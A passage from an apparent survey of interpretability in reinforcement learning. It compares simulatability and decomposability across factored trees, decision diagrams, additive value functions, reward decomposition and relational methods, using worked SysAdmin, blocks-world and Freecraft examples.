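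For the reverse case, imagine a light with ten switches that is on when an odd number of them are up. The reward is 1 for each step that the light is on. The effect of any one flip on the reward depends on the positions of all ten switches, and no sum of functions that each leave out a switch can reproduce the reward. But the optimal policy is one sentence in which every term is plain: if an even number of switches are up, flip one, and otherwise leave them alone.

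Mohan and colleagues observe that factored MDPs do not naturally lead to factored policies, although factoring both the states and the rewards can lead to a factored value function. In the SysAdmin policy, for example, whether the administrator reboots machine 3 depends on machines 1 and 2, because the administrator can reboot only one machine per step.

Researchers can combine simulatability and decomposability when they assess interpretability. Mohan and colleagues restate Lipton's criteria but decline to propose a metric because it might be too subjective. Instead, they check whether the pieces that a method works with are individually simulatable or make the choice of action more transparent. Glanois and colleagues are less strict about what counts as decomposable. For hierarchical methods, which divide a task into subtasks, they distinguish a "decomposable" high-level module from a "modular"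 one, where the only gain comes from dividing the task, but they add that such modularity may be regarded as partial decomposability.

### Whether a simulatable model must be decomposable

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arrange Lipton's criteria as nested classes, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

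A very small network is enough to test the first of these claims. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two unnamed numbers that an image-processing network has computed from a game screen, and let the policy be

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.8\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + 0.1)\\
h_2 &= \max(0,\; -0.3\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2)\\
\text{score} &= 1.2\,h_1 - 0.7\,h_2
\end{aligned}
$$

with action A if the score is positive and action B otherwise. For $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the hidden values are 1.2 and 0.3 and the score is 1.23, so the policy takes action A. For $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$ they are 0 and 1.5, the score is −1.05, and it takes action B. Each decision needs six multiplications, and the whole model fits on three lines. It is simulatable in terms of both model size and inference cost, but nobody can say what any of its numbers stand for. Under Lipton's definitions, then, the nesting fails.

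Naming the inputs would make the policy only partially decomposable. If $x_1$ were the distance to a ghost and $x_2$ the distance to an exit, $h_1$ would still be a weighted difference of the two distances, cut off at zero, and there is no obvious word for that quantity.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could reply that by simulatability they mean more than a person being able to do the model's arithmetic. They describe a simulatable decision tree as one that is fairly small and has few features, whose meaning people easily understand. If simulatability requires readable inputs, then simulatable models are by definition decomposable models of manageable size.

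But they do not apply this definition consistently. For linear models, they treat obscure features as a threat to decomposability and excessive size as a separate threat to simulatability. They count a single perceptron as simulatable without any condition on its inputs. They also say that no multilayer network has any of the three kinds of transparency, which would exclude the network above even though its arithmetic takes about a minute. And if the definition requires readable inputs, there is no word for what the MsPacman participants managed to do.

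A ship-docking controller is the opposite case. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) trained a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network, with a linear formula for each output at every leaf. The nine inputs all have names: the distances to the berth in two directions, the heading error, three velocities, whether the ship has hit anything, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The five outputs are the forces of three thrusters and the angles of two of them.

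The tree has 681 leaves, at depths from 5 to 15. Each leaf holds five formulas, each with nine weights and a constant, so the tree has 34,050 coefficients in addition to its 680 tests. Gjærum and colleagues conclude that the tree is decomposable but, for practical purposes, not simulatable. They judge simulatability by the size of the model, but a single decision takes at most 15 comparisons and 45 multiplications, which a patient person could finish in about eight minutes.

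Because each part has a plain description, the tree can run alongside the network and show how much each input contributes to a command. The display divides each term in a leaf's formula by the sum of the terms' absolute values. If the terms were 6, −3 and 1, the contributions would be 60%, −30% and 10%.

But it is less clear that every parameter has a meaning. Gjærum and colleagues added small random shifts to the search for thresholds, so each run produces a different tree. They see this as an advantage because it lets them explore several outcomes. But it also means that the exact value of a threshold on the distance to the berth may be due to chance.

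They also maintain that such trees are decomposable at any size if people understand the inputs and outputs. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues disagree. In their account, a small tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a still larger one with complex relations among features is only algorithmically transparent.

The disagreement arises because "decomposable" is used in two senses. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begin with Lipton's definition, but when they classify models, they call a rule set decomposable once it is too large to analyse without breaking it into chunks. In this second sense, the word describes what the reader has to do to the model. In Lipton's sense, adding a readable node to a tree of readable nodes does not make the other nodes less meaningful, so Gjærum and colleagues are right that size alone cannot stop a model from being decomposable.

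### Grades for relational methods

Glanois and colleagues apply the two criteria to eight kinds of solution for relational problems. Some are trees whose tests use first-order logic, with variables for objects, or higher-order logic, which can also have variables for relations and functions. Their survey gives these grades:

| Form of the solution | Grade |
|---|---|
| Linear value function shared by all objects of a class | Simulatable, in small domains |
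| First-order tree for the Q-function | Simulatable |
| First-order tree for the Q-function, learned hierarchically | Simulatable |
| Higher-order tree for the Q-function | Decomposable |
| Weighted sum of learned relational features | Partially decomposable |
| Relational naive Bayes network (a simple probabilistic model) | Partially decomposable |
| Gaussian process with graph kernels (predictions from similar past cases) | Partially decomposable |
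| Graph network (a neural network over objects and relations) | Partially decomposable |

In a note on the class-based value functions, Glanois and colleagues write that simulatability assumes small domains and "also implies decomposability here". The word "here" suggests that they do not think simulatability implies decomposability in general, although they take their broader definition of interpretability from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. They state the small-domain condition only for class-based value functions, even though a first-order tree can also become too large to work through.

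In the 2024 journal version of the survey, Glanois and colleagues keep all eight grades. They add that interpretability is generally a matter of degree, from deep neural networks to structured programs. They also say that it depends on the observer and that they usually take a system designer's viewpoint. An engineer who knows logic may find a first-order tree easy to follow when the person affected by its decisions does not.

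Glanois and colleagues assigned these grades by judgment. They do not report how large the trees were, how long a person needed to use one, or why they gave each method its grade. Kohler and colleagues instead measured individual policies, so a large tree and a small one could receive different scores.

Some of the grades seem inconsistent but can reasonably be defended. Linear value functions are simulatable when they are class-based but only partially decomposable when a program has learned the features, because a learned feature can be obscure. Gaussian processes are partially decomposable with graph kernels but fully decomposable as a model of transitions, where the researchers had built high-level knowledge into the model's structure. Graph networks receive a higher grade than a network that uses attention to relate objects, which Glanois and colleagues call "weak", perhaps because a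 graph network starts with named relations.

Other inconsistencies are harder to defend. Glanois and colleagues cite one method for factored MDPs as an example of a decomposable transition model, but grade it as simulatable in their table of such models. They also grade every method that directly learns a decision-tree policy as simulatable, regardless of the tree's size, even though they warn about very deep trees.

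Their treatment of formulas is the oddest. In one of the methods they review, a formula for the Q-function could contain at most six operators, constants and variables in total. They grade this method as only decomposable, below a tree of any depth, although almost anyone with a calculator could evaluate such a formula. Their grades appear to depend on the type of model, even where the definition of simulatability depends on size.

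Other researchers assign the labels differently. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods on 216 datasets and listed one main kind of interpretability for each. They agree that decision trees are simulatable, but they also list formulas found by symbolic regression as simulatable, and linear models as decomposable. They list naive Bayes under algorithmic transparency, while Glanois and colleagues call its relational version partially decomposable, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say Bayesian models can have all three properties. Because Billa and colleagues name only each method's main property, their list does not strictly contradict the others. They also say there is no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability across such different types of model, and they use measures such as tree size instead.

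### Asking people about both criteria

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked people separate questions about the simulatability and decomposability of mathematical formulas. Some reinforcement-learning methods use such formulas as policies, but the study did not involve policies.

A program generated 1,000 formulas from up to four variables, a few constants, and operations such as addition, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each participant answered eight multiple-choice questions, four for each criterion, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

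For simulatability, participants estimated a formula's output or picked its graph. One question asked for the value of

$$\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$$

at $x_1=8$ and $x_2=6.28$. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. For decomposability, participants judged how a formula behaves when one variable changes within a range and the others stay fixed. They had to say, for instance, whether it stays within bounds, is always defined, reaches zero or becomes negative. One example was $5\sqrt{\sin(x-3.14)}$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. It stays within bounds but is not always defined, because the sine is negative for positive $x$.

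Virgolin and colleagues recruited participants through emails to research groups and university departments, a mathematics forum on Reddit, and Twitter. In about 35 days they received 334 responses, or 2,672 answers. They then grouped the answers by four properties of the formula and discarded groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. The score for each group was the share of correct answers multiplied by average confidence. A linear model of this score, as a percentage, came out as

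$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c$$

Here $\ell$ is the total number of variables, constants and operations, $n_o$ is the number of operations, $n_f$ is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, and $n_c$ is the number of times one of these is applied directly to the result of another. Adding one more variable with a plus sign lowers the predicted score by 0.9 points. Taking the cosine of an expression lowers it by 4.1, and by another 4.5 if the expression is, for example, a square root. On groups held out of the fitting, the model accounted for about half of the variation ($R^2 = 0.545$).

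Length alone is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand a formula. A policy's byte count, such as the one Kohler and colleagues used, would hardly distinguish a cosine from a sum of similar length. However, Virgolin and colleagues' sample was small and its levels of expertise were unevenly distributed, so they did not analyse experts and beginners separately.

Virgolin and colleagues assumed that the two criteria were equally good measures of interpretability and pooled the answers before the analysis. The published results therefore cannot show whether people found some formulas easy to calculate but hard to describe, which would have been useful evidence about nesting. They released the survey data, so other researchers may be able to make the comparison.

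The decomposability questions also test something narrower than Lipton's criterion, namely whether a person can work out how the output responds to one variable. This is useful to know about a policy, but the variables are called $x_1$ and $x_2$ and do not represent anything. A participant could therefore answer all four questions correctly about a formula that is not decomposable under Lipton's rule on anonymous inputs.

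## Factored solutions: trees, decision diagrams and sums of local functions

In a factored problem, every variable stands for something, such as whether machine 3 is up. A solution written in terms of these variables therefore has readable inputs, but a reader must still follow how it combines them. Planning researchers have mainly used trees, decision diagrams and sums of small functions. They chose these forms to save memory and computing time, so any benefit to a human reader is a by-product.

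### Trees and how their branches multiply

*Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 2000) presents structured policy iteration, a method that avoids working through an MDP state by state. It stores the transition probabilities, the policy and the value function as decision trees, and treats all the states that share a leaf as one. The method alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it.

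The basic operation is a backup, which turns the values for a given number of remaining steps into the values for one step more. Suppose that only machine 3 in the SysAdmin ring earns money (1 per step while it is up), that each reboot costs 0.5, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. At the last step, the value is just the reward, so the tree has a single test: 1 if machine 3 is up and 0 if it is down. With one more step to go, machine 3's chances also depend on its neighbour, machine 2:

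| Machine 3 | Machine 2 | Value of doing nothing | Value of rebooting machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.855 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| up | down | 1 + 0.9 × 0.475 = 1.428 | 1.4 |
| down | up | 0.9 × 0.0475 = 0.043 | −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 |
| down | down | 0.9 × 0.0238 = 0.021 | 0.4 |

Rebooting any other machine lowers the reward by 0.5 and cannot help yet. Taking the best action in each row gives a value tree with three leaves: 0.4 if machine 3 is down, and otherwise 1.855 or 1.428, depending on machine 2. The policy tree needs only two leaves, because the administrator reboots machine 3 if it is down and does nothing if it is up, regardless of machine 2.

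The next backup makes the value depend on machine 1 as well. When machines 2 and 3 are both up, the value is 2.59 if machine 1 is up and 2.41 if it is down. Each further backup can add another machine to the tree and double the number of leaves, so after nine backups the value tree for a ten-machine ring may have up to 1,024 leaves, one for each state.

Trees do well on decomposability because each test concerns a named variable and the path to a leaf is a list of conditions. A single decision also takes little work, so their weakness is total size. Value trees tend to be larger than policy trees because they must separate states that differ only in how much reward the administrator can expect.

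*Approximate Value Trees in Structured Dynamic Programming* (Boutilier and Dearden, 1996) limits the size of value trees by pruning them so that each leaf holds a range of values, and proves bounds on the resulting error. In the example above, merging the two leaves for "machine 3 is up" removes the test on machine 2 and leaves a range from 1.428 to 1.855, without changing the policy. A reader can see from the range that the missing test could change the forecast by at most 0.43.

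### Decision diagrams: fewer nodes, more contexts

Trees are wasteful when different conditions lead to the same result. If a value applies whenever $a$, $b$ or $c$ is true, a tree has to store it three times, once per path. If the paths lead to further tests instead of a single value, the tree copies all of those tests too. *SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 1999) avoids this by using algebraic decision diagrams. If a tree tests the variables in the same order on every path, merging identical subtrees and deleting any test whose two branches lead to the same place turns it into such a diagram.

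A decision diagram can be much smaller than a tree that computes the same function. To compute how many machines are up in a ten-machine network, a tree needs 1,023 test nodes, while a diagram needs 55 and has 11 leaves. The diagram merges branches with the same count so far. At machine 6, for example, it needs only six nodes, one for each possible number of the first five machines that are up.

SPUDD carries out the entire backup on diagrams. For each action, it multiplies the diagram for the next state's value by the diagram for one variable's transition probabilities. It then adds the results for that variable being true and being false, which removes the variable's next value from the diagram, and repeats this for the other variables. It discounts the result and adds the reward, then takes the maximum over actions.

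Hoey and colleagues' main test was a factory that has to shape, paint and connect two parts. In a small version, the probability that bolting succeeds depends on seven variables but is always either 0.9 or 0. A table for it has 128 entries, a tree has 11 tests and 12 leaves, and a diagram has 7 tests and 2 leaves. For the larger versions, Hoey and colleagues compared their value diagrams with the value trees from structured policy iteration. With every variable written as true or false, some of the results were:

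| Problem | States | Tests in the tree | Tests in the diagram | Leaves in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factory | 131,072 | 9,513 | 828 | 147 |
| factory1 | 2.1 million | 44,304 | 2,169 | 178 |
| factory3 | 33.6 million | 193,318 | 4,711 | 208 |
| factory4 | 268 million | too large to run | 7,431 | 238 |

The trees could also use the original three-valued variables, which made them smaller. Even so, the tree for factory3 had 138,056 tests, 29 times as many as the diagram.

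Each path through a diagram tests a variable at most once, so looking up a value in factory4 takes at most 28 tests. But reading the whole diagram at ten seconds per test would take more than 20 hours. The table also covers only value functions. SPUDD produces policy diagrams too, in which each leaf lists all the actions that tied for best, but Hoey and colleagues do not report how large these diagrams were. The figures therefore show that the value functions compress well, but not whether a person could read the policies.

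Merging also makes individual nodes harder to interpret. In a tree, only one path leads to each node, so a reader can describe the situation there by listing the answers so far. In the counting diagram, ten paths lead to the node for machine 6 when three of the first five machines are up. That node still has a simple meaning, "three up so far", but the reader has to work it out because the diagram does not label it. In a diagram for a factory, the paths that meet at a node may have nothing in common except that the same values follow. Each test is as readable as before, but the best description of the node's context may be a long list joined by "or". A diagram can therefore be easier to simulate than the equivalent tree but less decomposable.

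The saving is not guaranteed. Because all paths must test the variables in the same order, some functions need an exponentially larger diagram than a well-chosen tree, although Hoey and colleagues thought such cases unlikely in practice. Merging also saves nothing if every state has a different value. This happens in their worst-case example, EXPON, which works like a binary counter: setting a variable to true resets all the lower ones to false, and the only reward comes when all are true. With ten variables, the optimal policy passes through all 1,024 states, each with its own value, so the value diagram needs 1,024 leaves. Yet the optimal action is always to set the lowest false variable to true, and finding that variable takes at most ten checks.

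Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues (2000), in *Optimal and Approximate Stochastic Planning using Decision Diagrams*, added an approximate version of the algorithm. Guestrin and colleagues tested such a version, Apricodd, on a variant of SysAdmin in which machines also run jobs. They limited its diagrams to $4000 + 400n$ nodes for $n$ machines. It matched their own method on networks of up to four or five machines, but its policies became worse on larger ones. A diagram with $k$ leaves can represent only $k$ different values, so as the network grows, more and more dissimilar states must share a value.

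### Eleven numbers in place of 1,024

A sum can represent far more values than it has terms. Guestrin and colleagues, building on a proposal that Koller and Parr made in 1999, approximate the value function as

$$V(x) = w_0 + \sum_{j} w_j h_j(x)$$

where each $h_j$ depends on only a few variables. The simplest choice for SysAdmin is one function per machine, equal to 1 if the machine is up and 0 if it is down. A ten-machine ring then needs ten weights and a constant, 11 numbers in place of a table of 1,024.

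Linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, can find the weights. For every state $x$ and action $a$, the program requires

$$V(x) \ge R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,a)\,V(x')$$

and among the functions that satisfy this, it picks the one with the lowest average value over all states. Without the restriction to 11 numbers, the answer would be the exact optimal value function. With it, the answer is never below the optimal value and is usually above it.

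A problem with ten machines and 11 actions has 11,264 inequalities. Guestrin and colleagues avoid listing them all by replacing the inequalities for each action with a single condition on the worst state. They find that state by eliminating one variable at a time, which takes little computation because each variable appears in only a few of the local functions. In an example with four variables, this takes 23 arithmetic operations instead of 63. Their construction is larger than the direct one for a ring of four machines, where the direct one has 80 inequalities and theirs has 115 inequalities and 89 equations. But its size grows with the square of the number of machines, while the direct version grows exponentially.

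If every machine earns 1 per step, the ring looks the same from each machine, so all ten weights can be equal and only two unknowns remain. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the usual probabilities, two cases determine the answer. If all ten machines are down and the administrator reboots one, the expected number up at the next step is $1 + 9 \times 0.0238 = 1.2142$. If only one is down and the administrator reboots it, the expected number is $1 + 0.475 + 8 \times 0.95 = 9.075$. The corresponding inequalities hold with equality:

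$$
\begin{aligned}
w_0 &= 0.9\,(w_0 + 1.2142\,w)\\
w_0 + 9w &= 9 + 0.9\,(w_0 + 9.075\,w)
\end{aligned}
$$

The solution is $w \approx 4.67$ and $w_0 \approx 51.1$. A person can estimate the value of any state by counting the machines that are up, multiplying by 4.67 and adding 51.1.

### Finding the greedy reboot by hand

In general, choosing a greedy action from $V$ in this network means looking up 6,144 next-state values. The sum makes almost all of that work unnecessary, because the expected value of the next state depends only on each machine's own chance of being up. Rebooting a machine raises that chance from $p$ to 1 and changes nothing else at the next step, so the gain over doing nothing is $0.9 \times 4.67 \times (1-p)$:

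| Machine | Its neighbour | Chance of being up without a reboot | Gain from rebooting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | 0.0238 | 4.11 |
| down | up | 0.0475 | 4.01 |
| up | down | 0.475 | 2.21 |
| up | up | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Koller and Parr (2000), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, showed that the greedy policy for such a sum can be written as a decision list, provided that each action changes only a few variables. The list contains every case with its gain, sorted from highest to lowest, and the policy takes the action from the first case that matches the current state. For ten machines there are 40 cases, plus doing nothing, and here they reduce to a short rule: reboot a machine that is down and whose neighbour is also down; failing that, reboot any machine that is down; if all are up, reboot any. The case for rebooting a working machine with a failed neighbour is never reached,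 because the case for rebooting that neighbour comes earlier in the list.

Guestrin and colleagues found that the lists in their experiments were short and grew roughly in proportion to the number of machines. For a network with a central server, the policy was to fix the server if it was faulty and otherwise fix any other faulty machine. Such policies are easy to simulate on either measure, and each condition has a plain meaning. However, the list can become unwieldy when actions affect many variables at once.

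### What the sum leaves out

The 11 numbers give the same value to every state with the same number of working machines. When five of the ten are up, the expected number up after the best reboot is 5.39 if the five form a continuous block and 3.57 if working and failed machines alternate around the ring. The formula gives both states a value of 74.5. Looking one step ahead with the same formula gives 73.7 for the block and 66.0 for the alternating pattern, so the estimate for the alternating pattern is at least 8.5 too high.

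This blindness to position can affect the decision. Suppose that only machines 2 and 3 are down. Machine 3's neighbour is also down, so the rule reboots machine 3 first, for a gain of 4.11 against 4.01. But machine 3 then has a failed neighbour and stays up with probability only 0.475. If the administrator reboots one of the pair now and the other at the next step, the expected number of machines up among 2, 3 and 4 changes as follows:

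| Order of reboots | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 3, then machine 2 | 1.52 | 1.97 |
| Machine 2, then machine 3 | 1.50 | 2.17 |

The expected number of working machines in the rest of the network is the same in both cases. The formula ranks the first order higher because it adds 4.67 for a working machine whether or not its neighbour is about to bring it down. The weight is a compromise between machines in safe and unsafe positions, but the 11 numbers don't show this, and a reader could mistake it for the value of a working machine.

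Guestrin and colleagues also tried functions of neighbouring pairs, which can represent such differences and gave better approximations. The pair functions would add ten weights to this example. Each term would still be readable, but the worth of one machine would be spread over three terms.

A greedy policy loses at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest one-step inconsistency in its value function. In this example the largest inconsistency is 8.5, at the alternating pattern, so the bound is about 153. This is uninformative, since no policy can earn more than 100 in total. Measured losses were much smaller. In networks with one server and up to six clients, Guestrin and colleagues' value function was off by 12%, but the policy was as good as the optimal one. In a one-way ring of eight machines, even with pair functions, the value function was off by about 10% and the policy lost 6%.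 A reader can therefore interpret the weights correctly and still misjudge what the states are worth, and the policy can be good even when the value estimates are poor.

The three forms can also be combined. Guestrin and colleagues write some functions as a set of rules and add up the values of the rules whose conditions hold. In a house-building example, finished plumbing, wiring and painting are each worth 100. A backup turns the painting rule into another readable rule, under which choosing to paint is worth 95 (before discounting) if the plumbing and wiring are done. Several rules can apply at once, whereas only one leaf of a tree can, so $k$ rules can produce up to $2^k$ different values. The reader therefore has to check every rule instead of stopping at the first match.

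Guestrin and colleagues obtained the optimal policy for EXPON using a sum of one function per variable and a constant, whereas a decision diagram needs a leaf for every state. On a problem designed to suit diagrams, their method and the diagram-based Apricodd found the same policy, but Apricodd was faster.

### Learned factored models

All of these methods start from known transition probabilities. Kearns and Koller give an algorithm that learns the probabilities when it knows only which variables influence which. It keeps a count for each entry in the local tables instead of for each state. In the ten-machine ring, each machine has four entries that apply when nobody reboots it, and every step provides an observation for all ten machines. The experience the algorithm needs grows polynomially with the number of table entries, even though the number of states may be exponentially larger.

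The learned model is decomposable, and an engineer can check its entries against a log. An entry might record, for example, that a working machine with a failed neighbour stayed up in 47 of 100 cases. Where the algorithm has too little data, its model sends the variable to a special "wandering" value that it can never leave, so the engineer can also see which parts of the model lack data. Kearns and Koller treat the planner that turns this model into a policy as a black box. They require it to return a compact policy whose reward is within a set factor of the best possible, but a person may still be unable to read that policy.

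*Learning the Structure of Factored Markov Decision Processes in Reinforcement Learning Problems* (Degris, Sigaud and Wuillemin, 2006) describes a system that also learns which variables matter. The system builds decision trees for the transition model as experience arrives, and plans with a version of structured value iteration, a close relative of structured policy iteration. A person can read these trees in the same way as trees written by an expert, but a learned test can be clear and still misdescribe the network. For example, if machines 1 and 2 usually fail together, a small sample may lead the system to predict machine 3's failures from machine 1, even though machine 1 does not affect machine 3 directly.

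### Splitting a Q-function by source of reward

Reward decomposition divides up the forecast itself. If the reward is a sum of parts, $R = \sum_c R_c$, then for any fixed policy the Q-function is also a sum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a)$$

Each $Q^{\pi}_c$ is the expected discounted reward from source $c$ alone. All of them must be computed for the same policy. If each were instead computed as if the administrator acted only to maximize the reward from that source, their sum would be higher than any single policy could achieve.

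The choice between machines 2 and 3 shows what the split reveals. Treating each machine's income as a separate source, the expected discounted income over the next two steps is:

| Source | Reboot 2, then 3 | Reboot 3, then 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 2 | 1.65 | 0.85 | +0.80 |
| Machine 3 | 0.83 | 1.30 | −0.47 |
| Machine 4 | 0.62 | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Total | 3.11 | 2.97 | +0.14 |

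Rebooting machine 2 first is slightly better because the extra income from machine 2 outweighs the losses on machines 3 and 4. A reader can see this reason in the rows but not in the totals.

Reward decomposition differs from a sum of local functions, where each term depends on only a few variables, so a person can compute it. In reward decomposition, each term has a named source but may depend on every variable, and a large neural network may compute it. A person can then interpret the terms' outputs but not the calculation behind them, so the Q-function is partially decomposable but no easier to simulate. Splitting the reward can also be purely a way to make planning more efficient, as when Sanner and Boutilier (2008), in *Practical Solution Techniques for First-order MDPs*, split up goals such as delivering every box to its destination.

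In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether reward decomposition helps people without expertise in AI. Their 124 participants watched a program play a simple real-time strategy game. One group saw no explanation. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the program's output. A third saw bars showing the expected reward of each type for each action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. Only the group that saw both scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation on how well they understood the way the program made decisions, so the study does not show that reward bars are enough by themselves. It also did not test simulatability, because the bars display only the results of the program's calculations.

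## Relational solutions: logical trees, rules and class-based value functions

Relational solutions use variables in place of named machines or blocks, so one tree, rule list or value function can apply to problems with different numbers of objects. This keeps the solution short, but the reader has to work out which objects the variables stand for in each state, which can take longer than reading the rule.

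### Relational Q-learning

Relational Q-learning stores its estimate of the Q-function as a regression tree (a decision tree with a number at each leaf) whose tests are queries about objects and relations. After each episode, the program turns every step into a training example containing the goal, the facts that held, the action and an estimated Q-value. This estimate is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the current tree's highest value for any action in the next state. A tree learner, TILDE-RT in the original version, then builds a new tree from the examples collected so far.

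Suppose that the goal is on(a,b), and that $b$ stands on $a$ with $c$ beside them on the table. As before, reaching the goal earns 99, every other move costs 1, and $\gamma = 1$. The first tree gives every action a value of 0. The program happens to make the three moves below, and later repeats them:

| Move | Estimate after the first episode | Estimate after the second episode |
|---|---|---|
| move(b,c) | −1 | 98 |
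| move(b,table) | −1 | 98 |
| move(a,b) | 99 | 99 |

TILDE-RT builds its tree from the top down. At each node it tries many queries and keeps the one that best separates high Q-values from low ones. Each leaf predicts the average Q-value of its examples. After the first episode, a good query is whether the action puts the first goal block on the second. This is why move(b,c) gets 98 in the second episode. Both $a$ and $b$ are clear after that move, and the tree already gives move(a,b) 99, although the program has never tried it from there. A table of Q-values would have no entry for that move until the program tried it.

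The goal can contain variables too. Driessens, Ramon and Croonenborghs, in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning through Goal- and Policy Parametrization*, describe a learner that practises "put block X on block Y" instead of "put block 3 on block 5", so the result applies to any two blocks. Here is a small tree of this kind, for states in which both goal blocks are clear:

```
goal on(A,B), action move(C,D)
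Is C the block A, and D the block B?
  yes: 99
  no:  Is D the block A?
         yes: 97
         no:  Is D the block B?
                yes: 97
                no:  98
```

In the state from the first section, $b$ is on $c$, and $a$ and $c$ are on the table. The goal on(a,b) fixes A as $a$ and B as $b$. For move(a,b), the first answer is yes and the value is 99. For move(b,table), all three answers are no and the value is 98. For move(b,a), D is $a$ and the value is 97. All three values match those in the first section.

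These values are exact for any number of blocks, as long as both goal blocks are clear. Covering either one adds a move to undo it, and any other move wastes a step. The tree has three tests, each stated in plain terms, and each leaf's value is 100 minus the number of moves to the goal. The tree is decomposable, and it is simulatable in both its size and the computation needed for inference.

In harder cases, where other blocks cover A or B, the value depends on how many blocks must be removed, so the tree needs more leaves as the stacks get taller. Policy trees only have to record whether a move is optimal, and they tend to be much smaller than Q-trees.

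Driessens and colleagues show a policy tree for on(A,B) that works with any number of blocks. The tree has ten tests below the opening query and 11 leaves that label a move as optimal or non-optimal. To make it general, they had to supply the predicate above(X,Y). They note that with only "clear" and "on", the program can still find an optimal policy, but the tree transfers less easily to other numbers of blocks. This is probably because "C is above A" must then be written as a chain of "on" relations, which can have up to two links with three blocks and up to nine with ten. Much of the tree's brevity therefore comes from a predicate that a person chose in advance.

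### Variables shared between tests

In a factored tree, the test "is machine 3 up?" means the same thing wherever it occurs. In a logical tree, a test can introduce a variable that later tests on its "yes" side refer to. Suppose that one test asks whether some block X is above A, and the next, on the "yes" side, asks whether X is red. The three paths mean:

| First answer | Second answer | Meaning |
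|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | At least one block above A is red |
| yes | no | There are blocks above A, and none of them is red |
| no | not asked | Nothing is above A |

In the second row, X stands for any block above A, so the reader must check all of them before answering no. A reader could easily misread the row and answer no after finding one blue block. On the "no" side of the first test, X stands for nothing, and no later test can use it.

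The test "is X red?" makes sense only together with the test that introduced X. This weakens decomposability even when every predicate is an ordinary word, because a reader can't interpret a branch of the tree on its own.

Driessens and colleagues encountered the same dependency when they considered how to revise a learned tree for a new task. If a program deletes a test, only the "no" subtree can safely replace it, because the "yes" subtree may refer to variables that the test introduced. To replace a test with a better one, they propose copying the old test and its whole subtree under both branches of the new test. Later pruning should remove much of the duplication. An engineer who edits such a tree by hand faces the same constraint.

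### One value function per class of object

The sum of local functions for SysAdmin had one weight per machine. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs*, give all objects of the same class the same local function. The value of a state in a world $\omega$ (a particular set of objects and links) is

$$V_\omega(s) = \sum_{C} \sum_{o \in \omega,\; o \text{ of class } C} V_C(s_o)$$

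where $s_o$ is the state of object $o$, possibly together with the states of a few objects linked to it.

The main example is Freecraft, a strategy game in which footmen fight enemies. In a simplified version, each unit is healthy, wounded or dead, and each footman is linked to one enemy. The value function for enemies needs three numbers, one per state of health. The value function for footmen depends on the health of both the footman and the linked enemy, so it needs nine. Two footmen and two enemies have 81 joint states, while five of each have 59,049, but both cases use the same 12 numbers.

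The program finds the numbers by solving the linear program from the previous section, extended to include several sample worlds at once. Guestrin and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough to come close to the solution for the whole distribution of worlds.

Sharing a function assumes that objects of a class play similar roles. But if only one peasant can build barracks, that peasant matters more than the others. Guestrin and colleagues therefore first compute a separate function for each object, then grow a decision tree that predicts these functions from the objects' features. Each leaf of the tree becomes a subclass. In a computer network with three legs, the tree divided the machines into servers, intermediate machines and end machines. A working server had the highest value because a broken one can start a chain of failures, and a working end machine had the lowest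 because it cannot affect any other machine. The subclasses are easy to interpret because an administrator could have guessed this order. The differences were small, and all the values were between about 0.46 and 0.474.

They also trained one value function per type of network on five samples of up to 20 computers and applied it to new networks. The resulting policies earned almost as much reward as policies planned for each new network separately.

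In these networks, every computer could act at each step. With a single administrator, the numbers would transfer less well. For the one-way ring of ten, the earlier solution was 4.67 for each working machine plus a constant of 51.1, or 5.11 per machine. Repeating the calculation for a ring of twenty gives 5.29 for each working machine and a constant of 3.46 per machine, because twenty machines share one reboot per step. The value of a machine depends on how many others there are, but the formula has no term for this.

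The Freecraft battles used a richer model, in which each unit had five health points, each footman was linked to a "buddy", and the local functions covered groups of three units. Guestrin and colleagues planned for three footmen against three enemies and then played the real game. All three footmen first attacked the same enemy. Once it was injured, one footman switched to another target, and when it was very weak, only one kept attacking it. The footmen won, and using the same functions, they also won with four on each side. With five on each side, they lost a close battle. Guestrin and colleagues attribute the loss to the enemies' positions, which the model leaves out.

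In a second task, peasants gathered gold and wood to build a barracks and train footmen, who had to kill a strong enemy. Guestrin and colleagues solved it for two peasants and two footmen, then applied the solution to a world with nine peasants and three footmen. The number of joint state-action pairs rose from about $10^6$ to more than $10^{13}$. In the small world, two footmen attacked together and died, and a third killed the weakened enemy. In the large world, the policy waited for three footmen before attacking, and only one died.

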